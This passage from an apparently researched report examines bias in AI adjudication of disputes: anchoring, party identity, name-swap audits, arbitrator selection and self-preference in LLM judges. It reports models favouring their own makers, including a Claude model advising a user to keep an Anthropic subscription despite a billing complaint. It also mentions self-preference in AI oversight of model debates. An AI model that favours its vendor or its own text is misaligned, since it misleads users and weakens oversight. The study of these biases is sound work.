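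A demand for money needs different treatment, because an arbitrator generally can't award more than a party has asked for. The adjudicator therefore needs to see the figure eventually, but it can first settle the questions that determine the amount and calculate the award from the contract and the evidence. It can then reduce the award if it exceeds the demand.

In the café dispute, the deduction for lateness is $12,000 for the full 24 days, or $1,500 if the email was a change order and only three days count. Both amounts are fixed by calculation, so an anchor can't affect them. An anchor can affect the estimated cost of repairing the cracked tiles, so the adjudicator should make that estimate from the repair quotes before it sees how much either party wants. A quote can also be an anchor if a party commissioned it, and asking both sides for one would at least keep the estimate from being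 based on a single number.

Deciding in stages can itself introduce bias. Wills cites research in which both the order of the evidence and making an intermediate evaluation biased legal professionals, including judges, and has tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for the same problem. A model that has written "the owner's complaint about the tiles is justified" may then estimate the damage more generously. The service can reduce this risk by giving each question to a fresh copy of the model and passing on only the answers that the next calculation needs, such as the number of days.

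Cleaning the file doesn't help if the human arbitrator who signs the award reads the original first. The settlement offer and the $40,000 demand could then influence the arbitrator's corrections to a draft that the model wrote without seeing them. The arbitrator should review the draft against the cleaned file and open the original only to check a deletion that a party has disputed.

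## Whether the identity of the parties changes the verdict

The café owner can leave a second mortgage out of the file but must give a name, from which an adjudicator may infer gender, ethnicity or nationality. The file also shows each party's role, such as claimant or respondent, firm or consumer. It attributes every argument to somebody, so the adjudicator may give the same words more or less weight depending on who seems to have written them. A tester can swap two names without changing the merits, but role needs a different test because turning a claimant into a respondent changes the case.

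### Personal traits in criminal sentencing

Detailed evidence on personal traits comes from criminal sentencing, where there is one defendant and no opposing private party. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity, keeping the rest of the case the same. They varied 65 such facts, which they call labels, and produced 177,100 versions. The labels describe the defendant, the victim, the lawyers, the judge or the procedure, such as the level of the court. For each label, they left out cases where the law makes it relevant, such as bribery cases when the label was the defendant's occupation. Sixteen models then passed sentence without giving reasons.

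The first of their three measures, inconsistency, is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when the label does. At temperature zero it ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17%. Some of these changes are noise, and there is no baseline from identical runs to estimate how many. Phi 4's inconsistency rose from 17% at temperature zero to 77% at temperature one, and nearly all of that rise must be random variation.

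Bias, the second measure, averages the noise out. For each label, Hu and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(sentence + 1) = case effect + *α* × label + error,

where the sentence is in months and the label is 1 if the changed fact is present and 0 if it isn't. The case effect absorbs everything particular to one judgment, so *α* compares versions of the same case. It multiplies the sentence by about e^*α*. A value of −0.14, for example, takes about eight months off a five-year sentence. These examples at temperature zero include several large effects and, in Phi 4's case, one of ordinary size:

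| Changed fact | Model | *α* | Change in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | Mistral NeMo | −0.140 | −13% |
| Defendant penniless, not with a million in savings | Mistral NeMo | −0.128 | −12% |
| Defendant female, not male | Gemini Flash 1.5 | +0.108 | +11% |
| Defendant female, not male | Phi 4 | −0.030 | −3% |
| High court, not primary court | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.091 | +10% |
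| Judge penniless, not with a million in savings | LFM 7B | −0.513 | −40% |

Picking out large estimates from several hundred exaggerates the problem, and most of the significant effects were between 1% and 6%. But for 14 of the 15 models tested at temperature zero, chance could not plausibly explain how many labels had significant effects. Testing 96 label values at the 10% level should give about ten false positives per model, and the models had between 12 and 39 significant labels.

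The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, shows whether a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for everyone, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because its errors are the same size for both groups. This measure treats the human judge's sentence as correct, which is doubtful if the judge was biased too. The models also missed the real sentence by 65 months on average, so the measure mostly compares large errors with large errors.

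The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In Hu and colleagues' detailed results, at least six models gave women longer sentences and only three gave them shorter ones, although they write that models which respond to gender generally treat women more leniently, in line with research on human courts. Defendants from ethnic minorities usually received shorter sentences than Han defendants, but two models gave them longer ones. A service therefore can't just correct for the familiar prejudices of human judges, because its model may not share them.

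More accurate models also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model which learns to predict real court sentences also learns the disparities in them. Noise could produce the same pattern, though, because inconsistent models are less accurate and their bias is harder to detect. The least accurate model, LFM 40B, was also the most inconsistent and had the fewest labels with significant effects.

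Most of the models were small, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and did not reason before answering, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. A 10% increase in the length of a criminal sentence also can't be converted into a probability of losing a contract dispute.

### Choosing between two people

Tasks in which the model must pick one of two people are closer to adjudication. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, tested 20 models on such choices in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was good for the person in half of the scenarios, such as those about a mortgage or a promotion, and bad in the other half, such as those about an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and stated genders swapped the second time.

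When being chosen was good, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. As with position bias, doubling the share above one half gives the net effect of the swap. The share of pairs in which the woman won both times was 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did, so gender decided at least one choice in eight. Being listed first had a slightly larger effect, with the models picking the first-listed person 57.2% of the time.

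In scenarios where being chosen was bad, the models picked men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. But when asked which partner was more at fault in a relationship conflict, they blamed the man more often. This was the only scenario with a significant gap, and also the one most like a dispute.

Ethnicity had much less effect. Most models showed no significant difference between Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Across all models combined, white candidates did very slightly worse in the favourable scenarios.

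Language models wrote all of the documents, and the names may be almost the only difference between two bland applications. Real files contain more evidence, so the names should matter less, at least when the evidence clearly favors one party.

### Judges and litigants from different groups

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which comes close to giving a sitting judge the same case twice under different names, a test that can't be done in practice. *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism* (Shayo and Zussman, 2011) studied Israeli small claims courts from 2000 to 2004, where cases were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. It found robust evidence that judges favoured members of their own group. The bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year.

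In an invented example of such a comparison, Arab judges accept 60% of claims by Arab plaintiffs and 55% by Jewish plaintiffs, while Jewish judges accept 50% and 60%. Neither gap alone proves bias, because Arab plaintiffs might bring stronger or weaker claims on average. But both sets of judges receive similar cases, so the gaps should match. The gap is five points in favour of Arab plaintiffs under Arab judges and ten points against them under Jewish judges, so the 15-point difference must come from the judges. The figures don't show which judges are biased, because nobody knows what a neutral judge would have decided.

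Shayo and Zussman (2017), in *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias*, found no general decline in the bias in 2007–2010, after the violence had subsided. The bias remained stronger in places that had seen more violence, and the judges' personal exposure to violence did not seem to explain this.

Identity can also affect how much a court awards. *Disparities on the Basis of Nationality, Ethnicity, and Gender*, a study of road accident compensation in Israel, compares injured people with the same occupation and earnings. Courts estimated lower future earnings for Arabs, women and Mizrahi Jews (those with roots in the Middle East and North Africa) than for Ashkenazi men, whose roots are in Europe. Israeli law forbids basing damages on statistics about sex or race. An AI adjudicator forecasting someone's income could easily make the same mistake, because such statistics are common in the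 text it learned from.

The evidence on judges is mixed. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, a judge's traits matter mainly when the case is about those traits. In one study they review, plaintiffs alleging racial harassment won 42.2% of the time before African-American judges and 20.6% before white judges. But studies have found no consistent difference between male and female judges in conviction rates or in ordinary civil cases. In Chicago's courts, where cases are assigned randomly, some judges showed a much larger racial gap in sentencing than others, and many showed no sign of treating defendants differently by race.

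They also warn that researchers usually set out to show that judges are biased, which probably makes judges look worse than they are. The same caution applies to studies of AI. A researcher who tests 65 labels will write about the ones that changed the sentence, and Rozado's null results on ethnicity are less likely to make news than the results on gender.

### Claimants and respondents

Bias towards claimants or respondents is harder to detect because the two sides don't deserve to win equally often. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte et al., 2025) tested three small models on 351 disputes in which a trademark owner complained that someone else's internet domain name was too similar to the mark. The complainant had won 66.7% of them, so an adjudicator that sided with complainants two-thirds of the time would not be showing bias, and one that split its verdicts evenly would be getting many cases wrong.

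Mistral 7B decided for the complainant in 349 of the 351 disputes. Its decisions matched the real outcome 67% of the time, the same rate as always choosing the complainant.

Llama 3 8B did best at recognising cases that the respondent should win, but it identified only 31% of them. With its overall accuracy of 72%, this implies that it ruled for complainants in about 85% of disputes. Measured against the real decisions, it ruled against about 7% of the complainants who should have won and 69% of the respondents who should have won. These two error rates show its lean towards complainants far better than the 85% does, because a model could rule for complainants exactly two-thirds of the time, about as often as they really won, and still be useless if it picked those cases at random.

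Pawar and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that the models had learned how such disputes usually end. Most registrants never answer the complaint and then lose the name, but the researchers kept only cases where the registrant did answer. A forecaster who can't tell which side has the better case can sensibly guess the usual winner. An adjudicator shouldn't do that, because a respondent is entitled to a decision based on the complaint at hand, not on how earlier cases ended.

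Rating each argument as strong or weak before naming the stronger party made Mistral more accurate in one kind of dispute but not in the other. In 104 Indian disputes between motor insurers and their customers, this step raised its accuracy from 44% to 77%. In the domain name disputes, its accuracy stayed at 67%.

The benchmark has a weakness too, because it counts the real decision as correct. If the human decision-makers leaned towards complainants, a model that copied them would look impartial. A tester could avoid this by writing mirrored disputes. In the café case, the contractor claims the withheld $18,000, while in a mirrored version the owner has already paid and claims the money back. The question of whether the email was a written change order has the same answer in both versions, so an adjudicator that answers yes more often when the contractor is the claimant is leaning towards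 claimants. The test should use only questions of law, because the answer to a question of fact may properly depend on which party bears the burden of proof.

### The stated source of an argument

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models rate a text differently when told who wrote it. Four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. Some prompts gave no source, while others attributed the same statements to another language model or to a person of a named nationality.

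When the prompt named no source, the models agreed closely. When it named a Chinese author, all four gave lower agreement scores, and the drop was especially large for the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The effect is therefore hard to explain as bias towards the developer's country.

In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Spitale concludes that language models make "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it measured agreement with opinions, not verdicts on evidence, and the blind ratings suggest an obvious remedy, which is to hide the parties' identities. But the result matters for a dispute between, say, a Chinese supplier and a German buyer, where the file attributes every argument to one of them.

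The source of a statement sometimes bears on the merits. An adjudicator should give less weight to a witness who stands to gain from the verdict, and may give more weight to an engineer than to a passer-by on why a tile cracked. The strength of a legal argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but hiding the author's name doesn't prevent self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text from itself or a related model, because this can happen even when the text is unlabelled.

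### Removing identity from the file

Blinding means withholding information, such as a party's identity, from the decision-maker. Telling a model to disregard the information is a poor substitute, as Christian and Mazor's experiment with user labels showed.

The first step is to replace each party's name with a neutral label throughout the case file, including in email addresses, file names and signatures. Random letters are better than "Party A" and "Party B", which suggest an order. The software should also remove titles, gendered pronouns, photographs of people, and the names of lawyers and their firms, since a famous firm's name may make a case look strong.

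The second step is to decide what has to stay. Often the adjudicator needs a legal fact about a party but not the identity behind it:

| In the original file | In the blinded file |
|---|---|
| The owner's full name | Party Q |
| "Mrs", "she", "her" | No title, "Party Q" or "they" |
| The contractor's company name and licence number | Party D, a licensed contractor |
| The owner's home address | Nothing, unless it affects which law applies |
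| The café's address | "The premises", and the law that governs the contract |

Whether someone bought as a consumer or as a business may determine which protections apply, so that detail has to stay. A person's age matters if the dispute is about whether they were old enough to sign. Hiding the complainant's identity is nearly impossible in a domain name dispute, because the adjudicator has to compare the disputed address with the complainant's trademark, which is often the company's name. Each party should be able to check the result and object, as with other deletions.

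A party's role is also hard to hide, because even if the software deletes the words "claimant" and "respondent", the adjudicator has to know who is asking for what.

The human arbitrator presents a practical difficulty. Arbitrators can't disclose their ties to the parties without knowing who the parties are. An arbitrator could check the names first and then work from the blinded file, but would still remember them. A service that wants a fully blind arbitrator could have its staff check for conflicts, or could send the arbitrator a list of parties from many pending cases without saying which case is theirs. (Blind appointment, which hides from arbitrators which party chose them, is a separate safeguard.)

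### How identity leaks back in

Masking has reduced bias in tests but has not always removed it. When Rozado removed the stated gender from the documents but left the names, the share of women chosen in favourable scenarios fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%. About two-thirds of the lean towards women remained, probably because first names reveal gender. Removing the stated ethnicity, again with the names left in, eliminated the small gap between ethnic groups. Neither test shows the effect of removing the names too, and the documents were applications and reports, not the two sides of a dispute.

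Even without names, the facts of a dispute can identify people. A dispute over a halal kitchen or a maternity uniform suggests something about a party's religion or gender. Small details, such as a café near a particular temple, a supplier in Izmir and an invoice in Turkish, may together indicate who a party is. A large company may be recognisable from its products, and a model may have read news reports about the dispute.

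Writing style also reveals identity. An owner who learned English as an adult may write "the tiles was broken", and an adjudicator may then find the whole submission less credible. The neutral restatement that protects against a polished advocate also helps with this problem. It should keep quoted contracts and emails verbatim because their exact wording may decide the case, so some signs of identity will remain.

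A service can measure how much blinded files still reveal about the parties by asking a separate model to guess each party's gender or nationality from them. If there are two equally common options, accuracy of about 50% shows that the blinding worked against that model, while 80% shows that the files still contain strong clues. Only a test of the verdicts can show whether the adjudicator uses those clues.

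### Auditing what remains by swapping names

A name-swap audit exchanges the parties' names and any matching details, such as pronouns, and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The tester should swap them in the original file and run both versions through the whole process, including the blinding. If the blinding works, the adjudicator receives the same text both times, and the verdicts should differ no more often than they do between identical runs. Any excess means that a name is getting through, perhaps in an attachment that the software failed to clean.

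Repeating the audit without blinding shows how much the model responds to the parties' names. Suppose a tester takes 200 disputes and gives one party a typically male name and the other a typically female one, then swaps the names and runs each dispute again. The party with the woman's name wins both times in 26 disputes, and the party with the man's name wins both times in 10. The winner therefore changes with the names in 36 of the 200 disputes, a flip rate of 18%, and parties with women's names win 54% of all verdicts. If the model favoured neither, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.1% of the time.

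Detecting a small bias requires testing many disputes. If changing the parties' names changes the winner in 10% of disputes and one group wins 51% of the time overall, a tester needs about 2,000 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level, and a service can run that many overnight.

The tester should use many names for each group. A single name may suggest a class or a generation as well as a gender, and the audit would then measure the model's reaction to that name rather than to the gender. Rozado used 200 first names for each gender and the same 200 surnames for both. The names also have to suit the facts of the dispute, since a model may respond to an odd combination rather than to the group.

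Swapping the parties' names can't detect bias that comes from other clues to their identity. If one party's phrasing still suggests a foreign speaker after the swap, both versions may produce the same unfair verdict. The tester can rewrite those passages in one version, have the parties' lawyers confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and compare the verdicts again.

To detect the influence of clues to a party's identity that nobody has thought of, a service has to monitor its results by group, as Rozado recommends. Unequal results are a reason to investigate but don't prove bias, because the groups may bring different cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims by firms are valid but only 50 of every 100 by consumers, and the adjudicator wrongly decides 10% of both valid and invalid claims from each group. Firms win 74 times and consumers 50. About 3% of the firms' winning claims (2 of 74) were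 invalid, compared with 10% of the consumers' (5 of 50). The adjudicator has treated both groups alike, yet two common measures of fairness differ. Rozado notes that this conflict is mathematically unavoidable when groups differ in this way, unless the decisions are perfect.

To do any of this, the service has to keep the parties' identities, which it can store in a separate record that the auditors can open but the adjudicator can't.

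## Who chooses the AI adjudicator and whom it is tied to

Hiding the parties' names from an AI adjudicator doesn't help much if one party chose the adjudicator because it tends to rule in their favor. That choice matters only if different models decide the same disputes differently, and they did on at least one set of real disputes.

In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Ast, George and Dean describe testing AI models on 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The complaints concerned problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and disputed card charges. Randomly selected jurors from an online community had already decided such complaints through Kleros, a dispute resolution service. The models worked from identical instructions and the same decision rules as the jurors.

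| Model | Consumer wins | Lemon wins | Lemon's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 | 95% |

These gaps are unlikely to be noise. Opus 4.8, the newer version of Claude, disagreed with Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, and in ten of them Opus 4.7 ruled for the consumer and Opus 4.8 for Lemon. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.2% of the time. The gap between ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 is about as hard to explain by chance, even if the two never ruled for the same consumer.

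The models' written reasoning suggests that they differed over the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and hadn't. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour more often than Opus 4.7 did.

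Nobody knows which version was right. Opus 4.7 came closer to the jurors' overall results, but jurors can be wrong too, and a similar total doesn't mean that the same consumers won. The law on who bears the burden of proof also varies. In the United States, for example, a bank generally has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed electronic transfer. A service should therefore write the burden of proof into its instructions, so that a software update can't change it unnoticed.

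Ast, George and Dean, who ran the tests, have a commercial interest in the results. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend deciding cases with large, randomly drawn panels of models, similar to the panels of people Kleros already uses. They have made their data available, so others can check the counts.

### How firms gain from choosing arbitrators

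Disputes between US investors and their brokers offer evidence on how much the selection of arbitrators matters. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 such arbitrations from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator, FINRA, sends both sides a random list of arbitrators. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined rank gets the case.

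Letting each side strike names from a list works only if both sides know whom to strike. Suppose a list has ten arbitrators, who would award a consumer 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the claim. A random pick gives an average award of 55%. If both sides know the arbitrators' habits and strike four names each, the two who would award 50% and 60% remain, and the average is still 55%. If only the firm knows, it strikes the four most generous arbitrators while the consumer strikes at random, and the average falls to 35%.

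Egan and colleagues estimate that a human arbitrator who is one standard deviation more industry-friendly awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. In the 536 cases for which they had the full random lists of candidates, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards.

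An arbitrator's specialism might explain some of this, but other evidence suggests that firms know more about the arbitrators than consumers do. Consumers whose lawyers specialised in these arbitrations got arbitrators whose awards were about eight points higher than those of arbitrators who heard cases from consumers without a lawyer. When FINRA limited each side to four strikes per list in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

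Arbitrators earn a fee only when the parties select them, so they also have a reason to change how they rule. Egan and colleagues model an arbitrator who thinks that a consumer deserves a share *b* of the claim but acquires a reputation for awarding *a*. The arbitrator's expected payoff is

P(*a*) × (fee − *θ*|*a* − *b*|),

where P(*a*) is the chance of selection and *θ* measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. When only firms know the arbitrators' habits, a lower *a* improves the chance of selection. Each arbitrator then tries to be a little more industry-friendly than the others, and the whole pool shifts. If arbitrators cared only about money (*θ* = 0), they would all end up as industry-friendly as possible.

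In the fitted model, assigning arbitrators without input from the parties would raise the average award from 53% of the claim to 61%, a gain of about $60,000. About 60% of the gain comes from ending firms' skilful striking of names from the list of candidates, and 40% from ending competition among arbitrators to be selected. A single well-informed consumer could strike names as skilfully as a firm but would still face a pool of arbitrators that had shifted towards the industry.

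The $60,000 change is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that consumers know nothing about individual arbitrators. The 61% is what arbitrators would award if they had no reason to please anyone, which may not be the right amount. In the model, the well-meant reform of doubling arbitrators' fees would backfire, cutting the average award by about six percentage points, because arbitrators would gain more from being chosen.

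### Which parts apply to AI models

A firm can select a model even more easily than an arbitrator. It writes the dispute clause in its customer contracts, so it could name the model there and leave the customer no candidates to strike. Before doing so, it could test every model on the market on thousands of old complaints. By comparison, even in the securities data, the arbitrator in an average case had handled only 11 arbitrations, which gives a firm little to judge by. Testing a model this way is cheap for a firm, but a customer with a $60 claim won't do it.

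Customers whose contracts name the same model version and instructions all face the same AI adjudicator, whereas each human arbitrator has a separate record. A consumer group could therefore help all these customers by testing the adjudicator once and publishing the results.

Competition could make AI adjudicators more industry-friendly, depending on who earns money when a firm selects one. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic sells its models for thousands of purposes and has little reason to adjust them to please firms in arbitration. A specialised service such as Arbitrus.ai depends much more on firms naming it in their contracts. It also controls the model's instructions, including the burden of proof, and can switch models.

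An AI adjudication service with business customers could come to favour them without anyone intending it. If the provider tries several sets of instructions and keeps those under which business customers renew, it will tend to keep the ones that favour them. In the model by Egan and colleagues, a human arbitrator's sense of fairness limits the pressure to favour firms. In an AI service, that restraint has to come from its staff, its reputation or the law.

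The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator avoids the most obvious form of the problem, because neither party picks the model and either can refuse to use it. But a contractor with dozens of disputes could learn which kinds the tool tends to decide for contractors and agree to use it only for those, while a café owner with one dispute has no such record. The association's Resolution Simulator would make this selection easier for the contractor if its forecasts resemble the AI Arbitrator's verdicts.

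### Arbitrators and the party that appointed them

In many commercial arbitrations, each side appoints one arbitrator and a neutral third person presides. A party will pick someone whose known views suit its case. Being appointed may also make the arbitrator favour that party, which is known as an affiliation effect. The two influences are hard to separate using past awards, because an arbitrator who sides with the appointing party may already have held that view before the appointment.

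In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) describe an experiment that assigned appointments at random. The 266 arbitrators read a short hypothetical case and said how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. Some learned which party had appointed them, and others did not. Those who knew were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. Puig summarises the experiment in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*.

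Blind appointment is meant to remove this effect by hiding from arbitrators which party appointed them. FedArb, an arbitration provider, notes that this fails if the parties contact candidates themselves. A reader of Puig's article added that arbitrators may guess who appointed them once they hear the arguments, since a party picks people whose views suit its case. Blinding also still lets each party pick a sympathetic arbitrator.

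Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, argues that researchers on this subject claim too much. One well-known study found that nearly all dissents by party-appointed arbitrators in investment cases favoured the party that had appointed them. Rogers replies that the study counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result, and that 78% of the tribunals were unanimous. She says the experiment's short hypothetical can't reproduce years of work on a real case, where other pressures, such as sympathy for the weaker party, might cancel the effect. She also objects that legal disputes often have no single correct outcome against which to measure bias.

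This last objection is weak against this experiment, which, like an order-swap test, varied only one thing and so didn't need a correct outcome. The objection about realism is stronger. Arbitrators have a lot of discretion in dividing costs, so a 20-point effect there doesn't mean that 20% of awards would change.

Rogers also defends party appointment as useful, arguing that a party-appointed arbitrator acts as a devil's advocate who stops the tribunal from agreeing too quickly and balances the other side's arbitrator. This defence requires each side to appoint an arbitrator. When a firm names a single model in its customer contracts, it chooses the only adjudicator. Courts have to deal with similar arrangements among human arbitrators. *Illusion Of Neutrality* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the Delhi High Court, in a dispute involving Axis Bank, examined the consequences of one party repeatedly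 appointing arbitrators unilaterally.

A language model has no career to protect, but its instructions can still create an affiliation. A prompt that begins "You handle disputes for Lemon" presents the model as working for Lemon. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, the label "my side" swung verdicts heavily towards one party, which suggests that such an affiliation could matter a great deal, at least for older models. This is easier to remedy than with human adjudicators, because the service can leave the appointing party out of the prompt and the model has no private conversations that could reveal it. To check whether this information would change the verdict, a tester can run the same dispute once with each party named as the appointer.

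### When the vendor has a stake in the dispute

A customer who disputes a bill from OpenAI would have good reason to object to an adjudicator running on an OpenAI model. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for this kind of bias in how models discuss bad news about their makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourably each model treated each company.

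Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers than on other companies. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no evidence of this. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 means a model is always favourable to its own maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. In one of the most lopsided answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription.

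Discussing a news story is different from deciding a case with evidence from both sides, so these results don't show how often a vendor would win. The direction of the effect also varies between models. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it is that language models will lead to human-level general AI by 2035, and varied which company the question mentioned. Some models gave higher estimates when the question mentioned their own maker, but Gemini gave lower ones.

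The way a service uses a model can increase the model's bias toward the company that made it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much models favoured their own company's services when writing software. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them by 19 percentage points when it answered directly and by 39 when it worked as an agent, in several steps. GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference when it answered directly but favoured its company's services by seven points as an agent. This is another reason to test the finished product when an AI adjudicator works in several stages.

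When the model's vendor is a party to the dispute, the service should use another company's model without waiting for test results. The rule that disqualified Lord Chancellor Cottenham applied whether or not his shares had influenced his decision. Hiding the vendor's identity from the model is no substitute, because the facts of a dispute about ChatGPT, for example, would reveal it.

Weaker ties are harder to judge. A large firm in a dispute may be one of the AI vendor's biggest customers or may have invested in the vendor. The model is unlikely to have this information unless it is in the case file, so the risk of bias comes mainly from the people who choose the model and write its instructions. Parties should be told about such ties, including those of any consultancy that helped build the tool.

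### When the judging model also wrote the brief

The AI Arbitrator uses OpenAI's models, and either party might write its submission with ChatGPT. If the judging model favours its own writing, a party that used ChatGPT would have an advantage over one that didn't.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 preferred their own summaries of news articles when comparing them with others. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it also increased, which suggested that recognition was part of the cause.

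Later work has concentrated on a problem with such comparisons, which is that a model may prefer its own text because it is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. For each of 20 judges, they calculated

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for other models' answers.

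Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. A party who drafts with the judging model could therefore be at a disadvantage. But these estimates depend on the two scoring models' ratings of which answers were equally good, and human experts agreed with those ratings on about 80% of a deliberately difficult set.

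AI judges can also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* tested whether answers from each of four families of open models got more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. No judge saw its own text, and the answers from its family came from a larger or smaller model. All four judges assessed the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain a difference in support. Each judge gave its own family's answers between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. The average across the four families was 6.7 points, which would be worth about $1,200 in the café dispute if the effect carried over.

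Familiar wording seems to explain much of AI judges' favouritism towards models from their own family. On average, a judge assigned each token of a related model's text about twice the probability it assigned each token of an unrelated model's text. Accounting for this difference cut the estimated favouritism by 61%. A judge can therefore favour text that resembles its own without identifying which model wrote it.

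Writing with any language model may give a party a larger advantage than writing with the same model that decides the case. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by those same models. On average, a model favoured its own descriptions by 1.9 percentage points more than expected, which could easily be chance. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. If the models' preference extends to legal submissions, a party who writes without AI help is at a disadvantage whichever company's model decides the case.

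An AI advocate's skill may still matter more than its model family, since the advocates that the AI judges liked most and least in Suttle and Lillis's trial both came from OpenAI.

Hiding which model wrote a text does little on its own to stop an AI judge from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the author reduced self-preference by only about 8%. Labels can still bias judges when writing style doesn't identify the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no labels, but the models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them.

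A service should therefore remove notes such as "drafted with ChatGPT" and even out the style. The neutral restatement that limits the effect of polished prose does this, provided that the same model rewrites both submissions. Structured judging may also help. Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. An adjudicator could decide each legal issue separately, though the experiment didn't test that. Self-preference also arises in AI oversight, where models judge debates between other models.

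### Approved lists and random assignment

Ast and colleagues propose lists of approved models, which an institution would test before parties could use them. The institution could run every candidate on the same set of disputes and publish how often each side won under each model. This would identify models that differ sharply from the rest, though it wouldn't reveal the correct win rate. Mirrored disputes would show whether a model favours claimants or respondents.

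A list of models does little good if the firm can pick from it. Of the three models in the Lemon test, Lemon would choose ChatGPT 5.5, and consumers would win three of the 99 cases. If each side knew the results and struck one model, Opus 4.8 would remain and consumers would win five. If the service drew a model at random for each case, consumers would win about seven on average.

Random assignment also removes most of the reason for a service or vendor to please firms, because a more industry-friendly model gets no extra cases. The institution should make the draw after the claimant files, record it, and allow a second draw only for a stated reason. But luck then decides some cases. The consumer with the disputed $60 charge, for example, would win with Opus 4.7 and lose with Opus 4.8. A random draw also can't correct a bias that every model on the list shares, and neither can the panels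 of models that Ast and colleagues favour.

### Disclosing and freezing the version

The parties should know the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and any ties between the vendor and a party. But disclosure alone mostly helps those who can use the information. FINRA, for example, sends consumers a report listing each arbitrator's past cases. Consumers could in theory use it to work out which arbitrators tend to give low awards, but Egan and colleagues think few would. A service should therefore publish test results in a form a café owner can understand, such as "in 1,000 test disputes, this version found for the customer in 50 and the previous version in 140".

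Freezing the version means keeping the same model, instructions and software from filing to award. Otherwise an update halfway through could change the burden of proof after the parties have written their submissions. Repeated runs are still necessary, because a frozen system's answers to the same case can vary randomly from run to run.

Freezing a model version for the life of a contract is less practical, because a dispute may arise three years after signing, when the vendor may have withdrawn the model. A service can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but the model's faults would remain, and regular users would have years to learn what sways it. The contract should instead name the procedure for choosing a model, and the service should test each new version before adopting it.

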